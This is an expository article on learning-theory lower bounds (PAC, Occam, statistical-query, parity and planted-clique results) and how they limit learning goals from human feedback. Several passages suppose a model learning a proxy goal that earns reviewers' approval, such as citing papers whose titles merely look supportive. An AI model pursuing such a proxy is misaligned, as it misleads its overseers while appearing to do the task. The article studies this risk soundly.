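# Lower bounds on learning from human oversight, and what pretrained priors change

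## What it means to learn a goal from feedback, and what can make it hard

Learning theory, a branch of computer science and statistics, studies what a program can learn from examples, how many examples it needs, and how long the computation takes. Some of its best-known results are lower bounds, which are proofs that no program of a certain kind can learn a certain family of rules without an enormous number of examples or amount of computation. Many of these proofs predate modern AI systems by decades, and they mostly concern abstract rules over strings of bits. They are relevant to AI training because developers now shape the behaviour of AI systems partly through human feedback, which is limited. If the rule people want a system to follow belongs to a family that is hard to learn, collecting the feedback more carefully may not help.

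An *oversight signal* is any feedback that people, or tools acting for them, give a learning system about its behaviour, such as a label, a choice between two answers, a numerical reward or a verdict. The *intended goal* is the target the overseers want the system to learn. A *proxy goal* is a different target that agrees with the intended goal on all or most of the feedback. The system picks a target from its *hypothesis class*, the set of targets it treats as possible.

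The usual standard of success is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. In the definition given by Reyzin (2020) in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, the learner receives random examples, each labeled by an unknown target in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must return a hypothesis whose error is at most ε, where the error is the chance of disagreeing with the target on a fresh example from the same source. The δ allows for unlucky samples. For an efficient learner, both the number of examples and the running time must grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

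### Three obstacles

A goal is *identifiable* if unlimited feedback would single it out. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, describes a problem in which a statistician looks for a hidden direction x in noisy data. The directions x and −x produce data with exactly the same distribution, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Human feedback has the same weakness. Suppose reviewers grade a model's research summaries but never open the papers it cites. Their grades can't distinguish the goal "cite papers that support the claim" from "cite papers whose titles look as if they support the claim", no matter how many summaries they grade. Only a different kind of feedback would help, such as grades from reviewers who open the papers.

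Sometimes enough feedback would identify the goal, but the learner gets too little of it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use bowls of oatmeal as their example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A target is a rule that marks each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible targets. Anyone who tastes all eight kinds knows the rule. With thirty features instead of three, there are more than a billion kinds, and if every rule is possible, tasting one kind reveals nothing about the rest.

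The *sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, given unlimited computation. Theorists relate it to the richness of the hypothesis class, which they often measure by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. The class of all oatmeal rules has a VC dimension of eight, but with thirty features it would be more than a billion. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) proves that a learner that must cope with any source of examples needs a number at least proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

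Learning can require too much computation even when examples are unlimited. Zhao (2026) works through an example from cryptography in *From Approximation to Emergence*. In a public-key system anyone can encrypt a message, so an attacker can produce as many correctly labelled examples as she likes by encrypting messages of her choice, with the scrambled text as input and the original message as label. A short private key fully determines the decryption rule, so in principle a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. But a program that learned to predict the labels of new scrambled texts would break the encryption. Zhao reports that Klivans and Sherstov used this argument to show that, if certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient program can learn a particular class of two-layer threshold networks.

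Some computational barriers are less solid than that one because they depend on the form in which the learner must write its answer. One example involves rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Pitt and Valiant showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient learner can always return a good rule of that same form. Zhao explains that a learner allowed to return a rule from a larger class can succeed by striking out candidates that the examples contradict. This requires more examples, because the learner is choosing among far more rules. More data can therefore sometimes overcome a computational barrier, and a proof that one method can't work efficiently is a reason to look for others.

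### Why some prior is unavoidable

If the learner has tasted six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and all were bland, four rules still fit, one for each way of labelling the two untasted kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, both predictions are right under one rule, both are wrong under another, and exactly one is right under each of the other two, so the average error is one half. The same count works for any six kinds and any labels on them, so every learner's predictions for untasted kinds are exactly as accurate as coin flips when averaged over all 256 rules. This is a small example of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s.

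Wolpert took the theorems to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, and their objection seems right. The average gives every rule the same weight, and under equal weights a tasted bowl carries no information about an untasted one. Using that weighting therefore assumes from the start that nobody can learn anything. They conclude only that no procedure that uses data alone succeeds in every situation, so each such procedure must favour some rules before the data arrive. Whatever makes it favour those rules is the learner's *prior*, which may be an explicit list of probabilities or a side effect of how someone built or trained the system. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) extends the point to deep neural networks, whose inductive assumptions are just as restrictive in kind and need study just as much.

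Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue that a prior needs no specialist knowledge of the subject, because a general preference for rules with short descriptions is enough for all structured problems. But the length of a description depends on the language used. *Solomonoff induction* points out that any predictor corresponds to some measure of description length, and so implements some bias towards simplicity. This matters for learning goals because whether "do what the reviewers meant" is shorter than "do what the reviewers reward" depends on which concepts the learner already has short names for.

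A prior can also favour some hypotheses without ruling any out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends using a very large hypothesis class with a graded preference among its members, which he calls a soft inductive bias. In one demonstration, he fits a 15th-order polynomial to data and penalises the higher-order terms more heavily. It performs at least as well as both a rigid 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on both small and large data sets. If a learner can rely on preferences instead of excluding hypotheses, then how much data it needs depends on how probable the prior makes the target, and the size of the class is a poor guide.

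### The Occam bound

The *Occam bound* quantifies this. A hypothesis whose true error is above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). A single bad hypothesis is therefore unlikely to fit all the examples by chance, but if the class contains a vast number of bad hypotheses, one of them might.

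Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, handles this by sharing out the permitted failure probability δ in proportion to the prior. A hypothesis h with prior probability P(h) gets the share δP(h). The prior probabilities add up to one, so the shares add up to δ. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δP(h) and solving for m gives

m = (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Strictly, P(h) here is the prior probability of the hypothesis the learner returns. But consider a consistent learner, which returns only hypotheses that agree with all the feedback, and suppose it always picks the one with the highest prior probability. If the feedback contains no mistakes, the target is one of these hypotheses, so the learner never returns one with a lower prior probability than the target's. We can then use the target's prior probability in the formula.

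Suppose the learner must be 99 percent accurate with 95 percent confidence, so ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. The term ln(1/δ) is then about 3. For a target with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰, ln(1/P(h)) is about 6.9, and about 1,000 examples suffice. For a target with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, ln(1/P(h)) is about 693, and about 70,000 examples suffice. The second target is less probable by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁰, but the number of examples grows only about seventyfold, because each halving of the prior probability adds about 69 examples.

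A prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to a description 1,000 bits long, or roughly 125 characters of plain text. Few people would expect to state everything they want from an AI system in 125 characters. Still, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the description, and 70,000 examples is not many by the standards of AI training sets.

Learners need many more examples when the feedback contains mistakes. When no hypothesis fits perfectly, the true error in Langford's general version exceeds the observed error by at most the square root of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m). To keep that gap within 0.01, the learner needs about 50,000 examples for the 2⁻¹⁰ target and about 3.5 million for the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ one.

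McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee assumes no relation between the prior and the source of the data, so a badly chosen prior weakens the guarantee but never makes it false. The user must, however, fix the prior before looking at the examples. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, which may be far more than a given problem requires. Langford constructs problems on which the bound is almost exact, so nobody can improve it for all problems without extra information about the problem.

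The bound also doesn't rule out a failure of identifiability, because it applies only to error on examples from the same source as the feedback, labelled by the same standard. The model that learned to cite papers with promising titles has zero error by the reviewers' grading. If the prior makes that proxy goal more probable than the intended one, the learner will return the proxy, and the bound will still hold.

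The bound's most important omission is computation. It applies to a hypothesis once somebody has found it, and the proof doesn't consider running time. A learner that tried every 1,000-bit description might have to test 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, a number with 302 digits. In the encryption example, if the private key is 1,000 bits long and all keys are equally probable, then by the bound about 70,000 message pairs suffice to learn decryption to 99 percent accuracy. An attacker can produce those pairs in moments and still be no closer to decrypting anyone's messages, because they would still have to search for the key. Wilson applies bounds of this family to real neural networks, including ones with billions of parameters, but only after the network has been trained by some other method, so the search is finished before the bound is applied.

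### Statistical queries

Theorists mostly cannot prove that no fast program can learn a given task, so the encryption argument relies on an assumption. They often limit how the learner may use its data instead. The most influential such limit comes from Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*.

In Kearns's model, the learner receives statistics about labelled examples instead of seeing the examples themselves. It submits a *statistical query* (SQ), which specifies a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and an allowed error τ, called the *tolerance*. It receives a number within τ of the true probability that a random example has the property. A learner might ask how often an answer is longer than 200 words and has the reviewer's approval, with a tolerance of 0.05. If the true figure is 0.62, any reply from 0.57 to 0.67 is valid. More generally, the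 learner can ask for the average of a bounded function over the data. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries and may not set τ extremely small.

The tolerance τ stands in for sampling error. Estimating an average to within τ from real examples takes about 1/τ² of them, times a factor that Reyzin gives as log(k/δ) for k queries. A tolerance of 0.01 requires tens of thousands of examples, while 2⁻³⁰ requires more than a billion billion. If the only evidence of the target in the data is a correlation that small, a learner restricted to averages will in practice never detect it.

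Kearns wanted algorithms that could tolerate mistakes in the labels. He proved that any class learnable through statistical queries is also learnable when random errors flip a fixed share of the labels, up to nearly half. Restricting learners to statistical queries is surprisingly mild. According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), researchers had by then found statistical-query versions of all known learning techniques except Gaussian elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations. Because of that exception, the standard hard case for statistical-query learning is parity functions, which depend on whether an even or odd number of hidden bits are on.

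Neural network training looks a lot like this. At each step, the training program computes how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on each example (the gradient), averages the results over a batch, and adjusts the parameters. For the squared loss, Zhao splits this average into a part that does not involve the labels and a part that is the average of the label times a function of the input, which is a statistical query. Zhao then shows that queries of suitable tolerance can reproduce an entire training run that follows the average gradient over the whole data source, with random noise added at each step. A lower bound on queries therefore also applies to this kind of training, unless the noise is extremely small.

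Ordinary training differs slightly from the statistical-query model because its averages come from actual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) gives a procedure that recovers an individual example from a series of such batch averages. Zhao cites work by Abbe and Sandon in which gradient training, with a specially constructed network and starting point, can imitate any efficient algorithm that learns from samples. Nobody deliberately trains systems this way, but the possibility means that a statistical-query lower bound is good evidence about training on large-batch averages and does not prove a limit on gradient training in general.

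### Hard classes and single targets

A worst-case lower bound over a class of goals means that every learner fails on some goal in the class, possibly a different goal for each learner. It does not imply that all learners fail on the same goal, because for any single goal there is a program that pursues it without any feedback. Wein makes the same point about finding a hidden group of nodes in a network. If the group's location were fixed, a trivial algorithm with the answer written into it would solve the problem.

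The main tool for proving statistical-query bounds is the *SQ dimension*, which Reyzin defines as the largest number d of functions in the class that are almost uncorrelated with one another. A learner with tolerance τ must make at least (dτ² − 1)/2 queries, because one query can correlate noticeably with only a few of the d functions, and an uninformative reply eliminates only those few. If d is 2¹⁰⁰ and τ is 0.001, the learner needs more than 10²³ queries. Because the bound depends on the class, removing every function but one makes it disappear, even though the remaining function is as intricate as before.

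The lower bounds apply in full if the intended human goal could be almost any member of a huge class whose members have little in common. If the goal instead lies in a small region that a sensible prior can pick out, the learner doesn't need to solve the problem that the bounds describe.

Zhao gives a reason to lean towards the optimistic answer. The hard examples in the cryptographic proof are encrypted random messages, which resemble neither natural images nor ordinary language. Practical learning may succeed because natural data have structure that these messages lack. This is a fair point about data but a weaker one about goals, because nobody has a list of human goals to check it against. Goals also contain details that seem arbitrary to outsiders, such as one user's tastes or one hospital's rules, and the scattered class may describe these details better.

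The overseers also can't write the intended goal into the program, because if they could state it exactly, they would not need feedback to convey it. They can hope for a prior that already puts substantial weight on that goal. If its prior probability is one half, then by the Occam bound only about 370 error-free examples are enough to reach the accuracy used above. A pretrained model might supply such a prior, but the 370 examples don't include the data and computation used in pretraining.

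## Learning parity functions from examples

*Parity functions* are the standard hard case for statistical queries. Their value depends on whether an even or odd number of the bits in a hidden set are on. Suppose every answer an AI system gives has 100 yes-or-no features, such as whether it cites a source or runs past a page. Ten of these features matter, and an answer's label depends on whether it has an even or odd number of them. The learner sees random answers with their labels and must work out which ten features matter.

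There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten features from 100, so identifying one of them takes about 44 bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no learner can reliably succeed with fewer than about 44 examples. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example rules out any given wrong set with probability one half. After 54 examples, the chance that some wrong set still fits is below 0.1 percent. A small number of examples is therefore enough to identify the target, and the difficulty is in finding the set that fits them.

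### Why averages reveal so little

A learner that can only make statistical queries, which return averages over the data with an error of up to τ, has almost no chance of finding the set.

If we write each feature as −1 when it is present and +1 when it is absent, the parity of a set of features is their product, which is +1 when an even number are present. When we multiply the parities of two different sets, any feature in both sets cancels, because (−1)² and (+1)² are both 1. This leaves the product of the features that belong to only one of the sets. There is at least one such feature, and under uniform inputs it is +1 and −1 equally often, whatever the other features are. The product therefore averages to zero, and the two parities are uncorrelated. Since this holds for every pair, the SQ dimension of the class equals the number of parities in it, 1.7 × 10¹³.

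By the same argument, a learner that has found nine of the ten hidden features and uses only those predicts the label no better than chance. The parity of those nine features is a different parity from the target, so it is uncorrelated with the label.

A query may involve the label in any way, but Reyzin gives an identity from Bshouty and Feldman that splits every query's average into two parts. The first doesn't depend on the target, so the learner could have computed it alone. The second is the average of the label times some function h of the features, where h lies between −1 and 1. Every query therefore amounts to choosing an h and asking how strongly it correlates with the label.

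No query h can correlate with many parities at once. As Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, the parities form an orthonormal basis for the space of all functions on bit strings, which means that they behave like perpendicular axes of unit length. By Parseval's identity, a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared correlations between h and the parities add up to the average of h², which is at most 1. So at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with h larger than τ, because the squared correlations of any more than that would add up to more than 1.

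Zero is a valid reply to a correlation query for all but at most 1/τ² parities, so it eliminates at most that many candidates, or 10,000 when τ is 0.01. Narrowing 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates to one therefore takes at least 1.7 × 10⁹ queries. The general formula based on the SQ dimension gives about half that number because it allows for slight correlations between the functions, and parities have none. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much, because a hypothesis can have an error below one quarter for only one parity.

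The bound also applies to typical hidden sets, not just unusual ones. A learner that makes a million queries and gets a zero each time has tested at most 10¹⁰ candidates. For more than 99.9 percent of the possible hidden sets, those queries reveal nothing.

The learner could ask fewer questions by demanding more precise answers, but each answer would then take more examples to estimate. At a tolerance of 0.001, the bound falls to about 17 million queries, and each reply takes about a million examples. The problem remains hard even when the replies are honest averages computed from fresh samples. Reyzin reports a theorem by Yang showing that a learner that relies on such averages still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension. Here that means trillions of examples, although 54 contain enough information to determine the answer.

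Parities matter even if they look artificial, because more ordinary kinds of rules can express them. Reyzin gives a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) that computes the parity of three bits with seven nodes. A tree with n nodes can compute the parity of about log n bits, chosen from n. The SQ dimension of the class of all such trees therefore grows faster than any polynomial in n, and so does that of the class of "A or B or C" rules from the previous section. Knowing only that the overseers' rule fits on a reasonably large flowchart doesn't rule out the hard cases.

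### Adding examples together

Learners that work with individual examples can do far better. Suppose each feature is 1 or 0, and let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is in the hidden set and 0 if it isn't. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, each labelled example is then a linear equation in the unknowns sᵢ.

Suppose there are three features. An answer with features 1 and 2 has the label 1 (odd), so s₁ + s₂ = 1. An answer with features 2 and 3 also has the label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1. An answer with all three has the label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden set consists of features 1 and 3.

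This method, Gaussian elimination, needs roughly 100 examples when there are 100 features, plus a few spares in case some equations follow from others, and about a million elementary steps. It needs more than the minimum of about 44 examples because it doesn't use the fact that only ten features matter.

The statistical-query bound doesn't apply to elimination because elimination adds particular examples together instead of averaging over them. It also has to add many of them. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman considered learners that can ask for statistics about groups of examples, such as how often two random answers share a label. They proved that groups of up to about log n examples don't help, in the sense that if such a learner can learn a class, an ordinary statistical-query learner can predict it at least slightly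 better than chance. With n = 100 features, elimination typically adds about 50 examples to isolate a single unknown.

Those long sums make elimination sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose reviewers get each label wrong independently with probability η. Blum and colleagues show that the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, a sum of two labels is correct 82 percent of the time, and a sum of 50 is correct about 50.0007 percent of the time, so the equations that elimination produces are practically random.

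At this size, a learner can still succeed by trial and error. About one in 38,000 random batches of 100 examples contains no mistakes, so a computer can run elimination on one batch after another, check each solution against other examples, and soon find the right one. This method is impractical with 1,000 features, because the chance of drawing a batch without mistakes falls to about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Blum and colleagues found a better method, which uses a huge number of examples to keep the sums short. With 100 features, the learner can draw about 134 million examples and divide each into four blocks of 25 bits. It sorts the examples by their last block and adds together those that match there, so that the last block becomes all zeros. It then does the same for the next two blocks. This leaves over 33 million examples, each a sum of only eight originals. With a probability of about 63 percent, at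 least one of them has the first feature on and everything else off. Its label shows whether the first feature is in the hidden set, but with 10 percent noise in the original labels, it is right only about 58 percent of the time. A majority vote over several hundred such batches gives a reliable answer, and the learner can find the other features in the same way.

For n features and any fixed noise rate below one half, the method takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and about as much time. This growth is subexponential, slower than 2ⁿ but faster than any polynomial. The method is impractical for human oversight because no group of reviewers will supply hundreds of batches of 134 million labels. The result matters more as a warning about the theory, because it gave the first example of a class that is efficiently learnable from noisy labels but not through statistical queries.

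Servedio still lists this method as the best known for noisy parity, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists. When only k features matter, trying every set of k features takes about n^k steps. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), the known algorithms reduce this only to n^(ck) for some constant c below 1. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm is impossible, but theorists rely heavily on the assumption that it is. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) derives a hardness result from it.

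The boundary moves when noise is low. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies a related problem in which each example has only a few features on and the noise rate shrinks as n grows. Plain Gaussian elimination works once mistakes are rarer than about one in n. Bangachev extends the range of noise rates for which a fast algorithm exists, using a connection to a 2009 paper that AI found. All four algorithms in the note look for a set of examples that cancel out and that is small enough to probably contain no mistakes.

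### Choosing the inputs

The problem becomes easy if the learner can choose its examples instead of taking whatever arrives. It picks any answer and asks for the label, then changes one feature and asks again. That feature is in the hidden set if and only if the label changes. By testing every feature this way, the learner finds the whole set with 101 labels.

Noise does little damage to this method because each comparison uses only two labels. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, a comparison gives the wrong answer 18 percent of the time. If the learner makes 45 comparisons for each feature and takes a majority vote, it finds the entire set with 99 percent confidence from 9,000 labels.

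Theorists call requests for the labels of chosen inputs *membership queries*. These queries also help with learning rules other than parities. Servedio discusses rules that depend in any way on k of n features. With membership queries, a learner can find the relevant features by binary search and learn the rule in time polynomial in n and 2^k. No known method that uses only random examples from an arbitrary source is faster than trying all of the roughly n^k sets of k features.

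The kind of feedback can therefore matter more than the amount. A developer who suspects that reviewers' approval depends on a complicated combination of features would do better to show them pairs of answers that differ in one feature than to collect another million ordinary grades. This works only if someone knows what the features are and can change one without changing the others, and if reviewers give sensible verdicts on altered answers that no system would normally produce. The reviewers' mistakes must also be independent. A reviewer who always misjudges one answer will misjudge it in all 45 comparisons, so the learner should start each comparison from a different answer.

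### How far the bound covers neural networks

Neural networks mostly learn from averages of gradients, so a parity ought to be hard for them unless training begins from a specially constructed starting point. The gradient on a single example usually contains the input multiplied by some measure of the error, so a program that sees these gradients one by one could recover the examples and run Gaussian elimination on them. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, showed that from such a starting point, ordinary training on single examples learns parities, even with some noise, while gradient descent on noisy averages fails.

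*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* shows that batch size and numerical precision determine whether averaging gradients limits training to what statistical queries can do. Replacing one example in a batch of b changes the average by roughly 1/b. If the program computes gradients much more finely than that, the average still contains information about individual examples, and training can in principle go beyond statistical queries. If the rounding error is well above 1/√b, the usual size of sampling error, training can do no more than statistical queries can. No one has seen a network with ordinary random starting weights learn to use Gaussian elimination.

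Ordinary networks can learn small parities. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of networks to find k hidden bits among n. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time, then jumped. On small instances, the jump came after about n^(O(k)) steps, close to the statistical-query bound. They showed that training steadily strengthens the right features long before the error rate changes, so the networks weren't finding the answer by random search.

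The gradient for the weight on feature i depends on the average of the label times feature i times the neuron's slope (how strongly the neuron responds to a small change in its input). If feature i is in the hidden set, multiplying it by the label cancels it, leaving a parity of k − 1 features. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 features. A neuron that starts with roughly equal weights correlates slightly more with smaller parities, so the weights on hidden features get slightly larger gradients. For suitable neurons, Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, give the gradient sizes as about n^(−(k−1)/2) for hidden features and n^(−(k+1)/2) for the others. With k = 3 hidden features among n = 100, and ignoring constant factors, these are 1/100 and 1/10,000, and a training program can detect the difference.

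Gradient descent can't find ten hidden features among 100 from a realistic number of examples. A neuron that treats all features alike has the same correlation with every nine-feature parity. There are 1.9 × 10¹² of these parities, and by Parseval's identity the squared correlations add up to at most 1, so each correlation is below one in a million. Detecting an average that small takes more than a trillion examples. Understandably, experiments keep to easier problems. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a faster training method and tests it on two hidden features among 400, three among 100 and four among 50. Each of these problems has at most about 230,000 possible sets of hidden features.

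Later theory has brought the upper and lower bounds closer together. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) cites Kou and others (2024) for the result that statistical-query learners need on the order of n^(k−1) examples to do even slightly better than chance, and that about n examples are enough when k = 2. Singh and colleagues find the same quantity in an idealised model of training, where the number of examples times the network's effective width (roughly, how many different responses its neurons provide) must reach about n^(k−1). A wider network can therefore learn from fewer examples, but the required product still grows by a factor of n with each extra hidden feature.

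All these bounds concern classes of parities, and a worst-case bound over a class doesn't make any particular member hard. Yet in practice, standard training fails on particular parities too, including the parity of all the features, where there is no hidden set to find. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves a result that explains this. It considers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can represent the parity of k features exactly with k + 1 neurons. Training uses perturbed gradient descent, which follows the exact average gradient and adds a little random noise at each step. For any fixed parity on enough features, training from random weights almost certainly ends with the network's output having a correlation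 with the parity within e^(−k/18) of zero, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in k.

A ReLU neuron is either on or off for a given input, and its gradient depends on how strongly that on-off pattern correlates with the parity. Shoshani and Shamir show that for a parity of k features, the average squared correlation over random weights is below 6e^(−k/4). They write the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs. The chance that a random neuron is on for both inputs depends only on the angle between them, so they expand it as a power series in the inputs' overlap. Terms of degree below k can't involve all k features, so they average to zero against the parity, leaving only the tiny later terms. The gradients are therefore much smaller than the added noise, and the weights follow a random walk. Some weights do have large gradients, such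 as equal weights on exactly the right features, but a random walk is very unlikely to reach them.

The theorem has narrow conditions. It assumes a simple loss that rewards correlation with the target, and for the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir prove a result only for a single neuron. The theorem doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, the method developers use, although Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that this method fails to learn parities across a very broad range of networks. Its constants are also so large that, with 1,000 neurons, 1,000 features and starting weights of about 0.01, the theorem applies only to parities of at least 790 features, which excludes our ten-feature case.

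Even so, the theorem weakens one reason for optimism about learning human goals, namely that lower bounds over huge classes might not matter because the overseers have only one goal in mind. Having a single goal doesn't help if that goal behaves like a large parity and the network starts from weights unrelated to it. The proof depends on the random start, so the theorem doesn't apply to a pretrained network.

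### When approval behaves like a parity

A learner that works with averages can find a human goal piece by piece if the goal's parts show up separately in the feedback. This means that approval is more likely when each relevant feature is right, even while the others vary as they do in the data. If approval is no more likely until every other relevant feature is also accounted for, the learner has to learn a parity function.

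Suppose a model writes physics calculations, each with 100 places where it must choose a convention. In ten of those places, the wrong choice reverses the sign of the final result, and in the other 90 it has no effect. The reviewer checks only the final sign. Two wrong choices cancel, so the reviewer approves exactly when the number of wrong choices among the ten is even. A model that gets nine of the ten right and picks the tenth at random is approved half the time, the same as a model that picks all ten at random. The approvals also don't identify the intended goal, because a calculation with two errors gets the same verdict as one with none. Marking each step would solve both problems.

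Reviewers of replies to customers might look for ten of 100 features, including politeness, an answer to the question and the correct refund policy. If each of the ten raises the chance of approval by five percentage points, regardless of the others, then each has a correlation of 0.05 with approval, and the other 90 features have none. A hundred statistical queries with a tolerance of 0.01 find all ten. The learner can answer all the queries with 99 percent confidence from the same 200,000 or so graded replies, using simple arithmetic.

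Strict reviewers don't necessarily create a parity. Suppose they approve a reply only if it has all ten qualities, so that one in 1,024 random replies passes. After 20 approvals, which take about 20,000 replies, it's very unlikely that any irrelevant feature has been present in every approved reply. The learner can therefore find the ten qualities by looking for the features that all approved replies share, without searching through trillions of combinations.

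The wait for a first success becomes a serious problem when success requires many steps. Amani and colleagues gave a small language model a task with 16 linked steps, each a parity of three bits, and gave it full reward only if every step was correct. A random attempt succeeds about once in 65,536 tries. Supervised training on 1,024 examples followed by reinforcement learning taught the model only the output format. They then revealed most of a correct solution, let the model finish it, and shortened the hint as the model improved. With only the last step missing, a guess succeeds half the time, and the model can learn that changing one bit of its answer requires changing another. The model learned the whole task this way in under 700 training iterations. The method requires correct solutions, which overseers may not have.

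Most of what people want from AI systems probably resembles the customer replies more than the sign conventions, because people usually notice when an answer is better in one respect and can often say so. We can also expect partial credit because real answers aren't random. Suppose the physics model already makes each of the ten choices correctly 95 percent of the time. The reviewer then approves about 69 percent of calculations in which a given choice is right and about 31 percent of those in which it is wrong. The reviewer's rule is still a parity, but each choice now has a large effect on approval, so average approval rates are enough to find the rule. A parity is hard to learn only while the model is close to guessing on most of the relevant features.

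## Finding a hidden clique or a sparse direction in noisy data

Several problems from ordinary statistics are hard in the same way as learning parity functions from noisy labels. Parity functions are algebraic, and Gaussian elimination solves them when the labels contain no mistakes, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for these statistical problems. Theorists say that such a problem has a *computational-statistical gap*: over some range of sample sizes or signal strengths, an exhaustive search would find the target but no known efficient algorithm does.

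### Planted clique

The best-known example is the *planted clique* problem. Each pair among a million people tosses a coin to decide whether to become friends. Someone then secretly picks k of the people and makes them all friends with each other. The task is to find this group from the list of friendships. In graph terms, the people are vertices, the friendships are edges, and a group whose members are all friends with each other is a *clique*.

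Cliques also arise by chance, but only small ones. A group of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so the chance that all of them are friends is 2⁻⁷⁸⁰. A million people can form about 10¹⁹² such groups, so the expected number of chance cliques of this size is about 10⁻⁴³. A clique of 40 is therefore almost certainly the planted one. For n people, the largest chance clique has about 2 log₂ n members, or 40 when n is a million. (Smaller terms omitted from this formula reduce the true figure to about 33.) As Wein explains, exhaustive search can identify the planted clique once k is slightly above this threshold. Slightly below it, no method can tell whether the graph contains a planted clique.

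*Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues, 2012) describes the exhaustive search. It checks every group of 2 log₂ n people and, whenever one forms a clique, collects everyone who is friends with all its members. There are 10¹⁹² such groups, too many to check. Building cliques one person at a time skips most of them, but the graph still contains more than 10⁴⁶ chance cliques of 16 people, and almost none of those lead to the hidden clique.

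Fast methods rely on cruder signs of a clique, such as how many friends each person has. Each person has about 500,000 friends, and that number typically varies by about 500. Joining a clique of k people adds about k/2 friends, since half of the clique would have been friends anyway. In a clique of 10,000, the extra 5,000 friends are ten times the typical variation, so the members are the 10,000 people with the most friends. In a clique of 1,000, the extra 500 friends only equal the typical variation, which is too little to pick the members out of a million people.

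A method can still find cliques of about 1,000 by combining weak evidence from the whole graph. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, list several such methods, including some based on eigenvectors, which are the main patterns of variation in the table of friendships. All of them need a clique whose size is at least some constant times √n, and √n is 1,000 here. An algorithm from 2015 finds cliques of size 0.61√n in little more than the time needed to read the graph. Kunisky and Mao's algorithm finds cliques of about 0.33√n in roughly the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices.

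An algorithm can also find smaller cliques by running longer. It guesses two members and keeps only the people who are friends with both. If the guess is right, about a quarter of the people remain, including the rest of the clique, so the clique is now twice as large relative to the square root of the number of people. But when k is near √n, only about one in n random pairs belongs to the clique. Halving the smallest detectable clique therefore multiplies the running time by about n, and the method runs in polynomial time only while k is at least a fixed fraction of √n.

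Feldman and colleagues proved that learners restricted to statistical queries can't do better. They used a two-sided version of the problem, with n people on the left, n on the right, and friendships only across the middle. Each person on the left is one random example, a list of n bits recording which people on the right are their friends. With probability k/n, that person belongs to the hidden group and is friends with all k hidden people on the right. If the hidden group is smaller than n^(½−δ), for any fixed δ above zero, a learner that receives answers about as accurate as averages over real samples needs n^(Ω(log n)) queries to detect it. That number grows faster than any polynomial and is about as many steps as exhaustive search takes.

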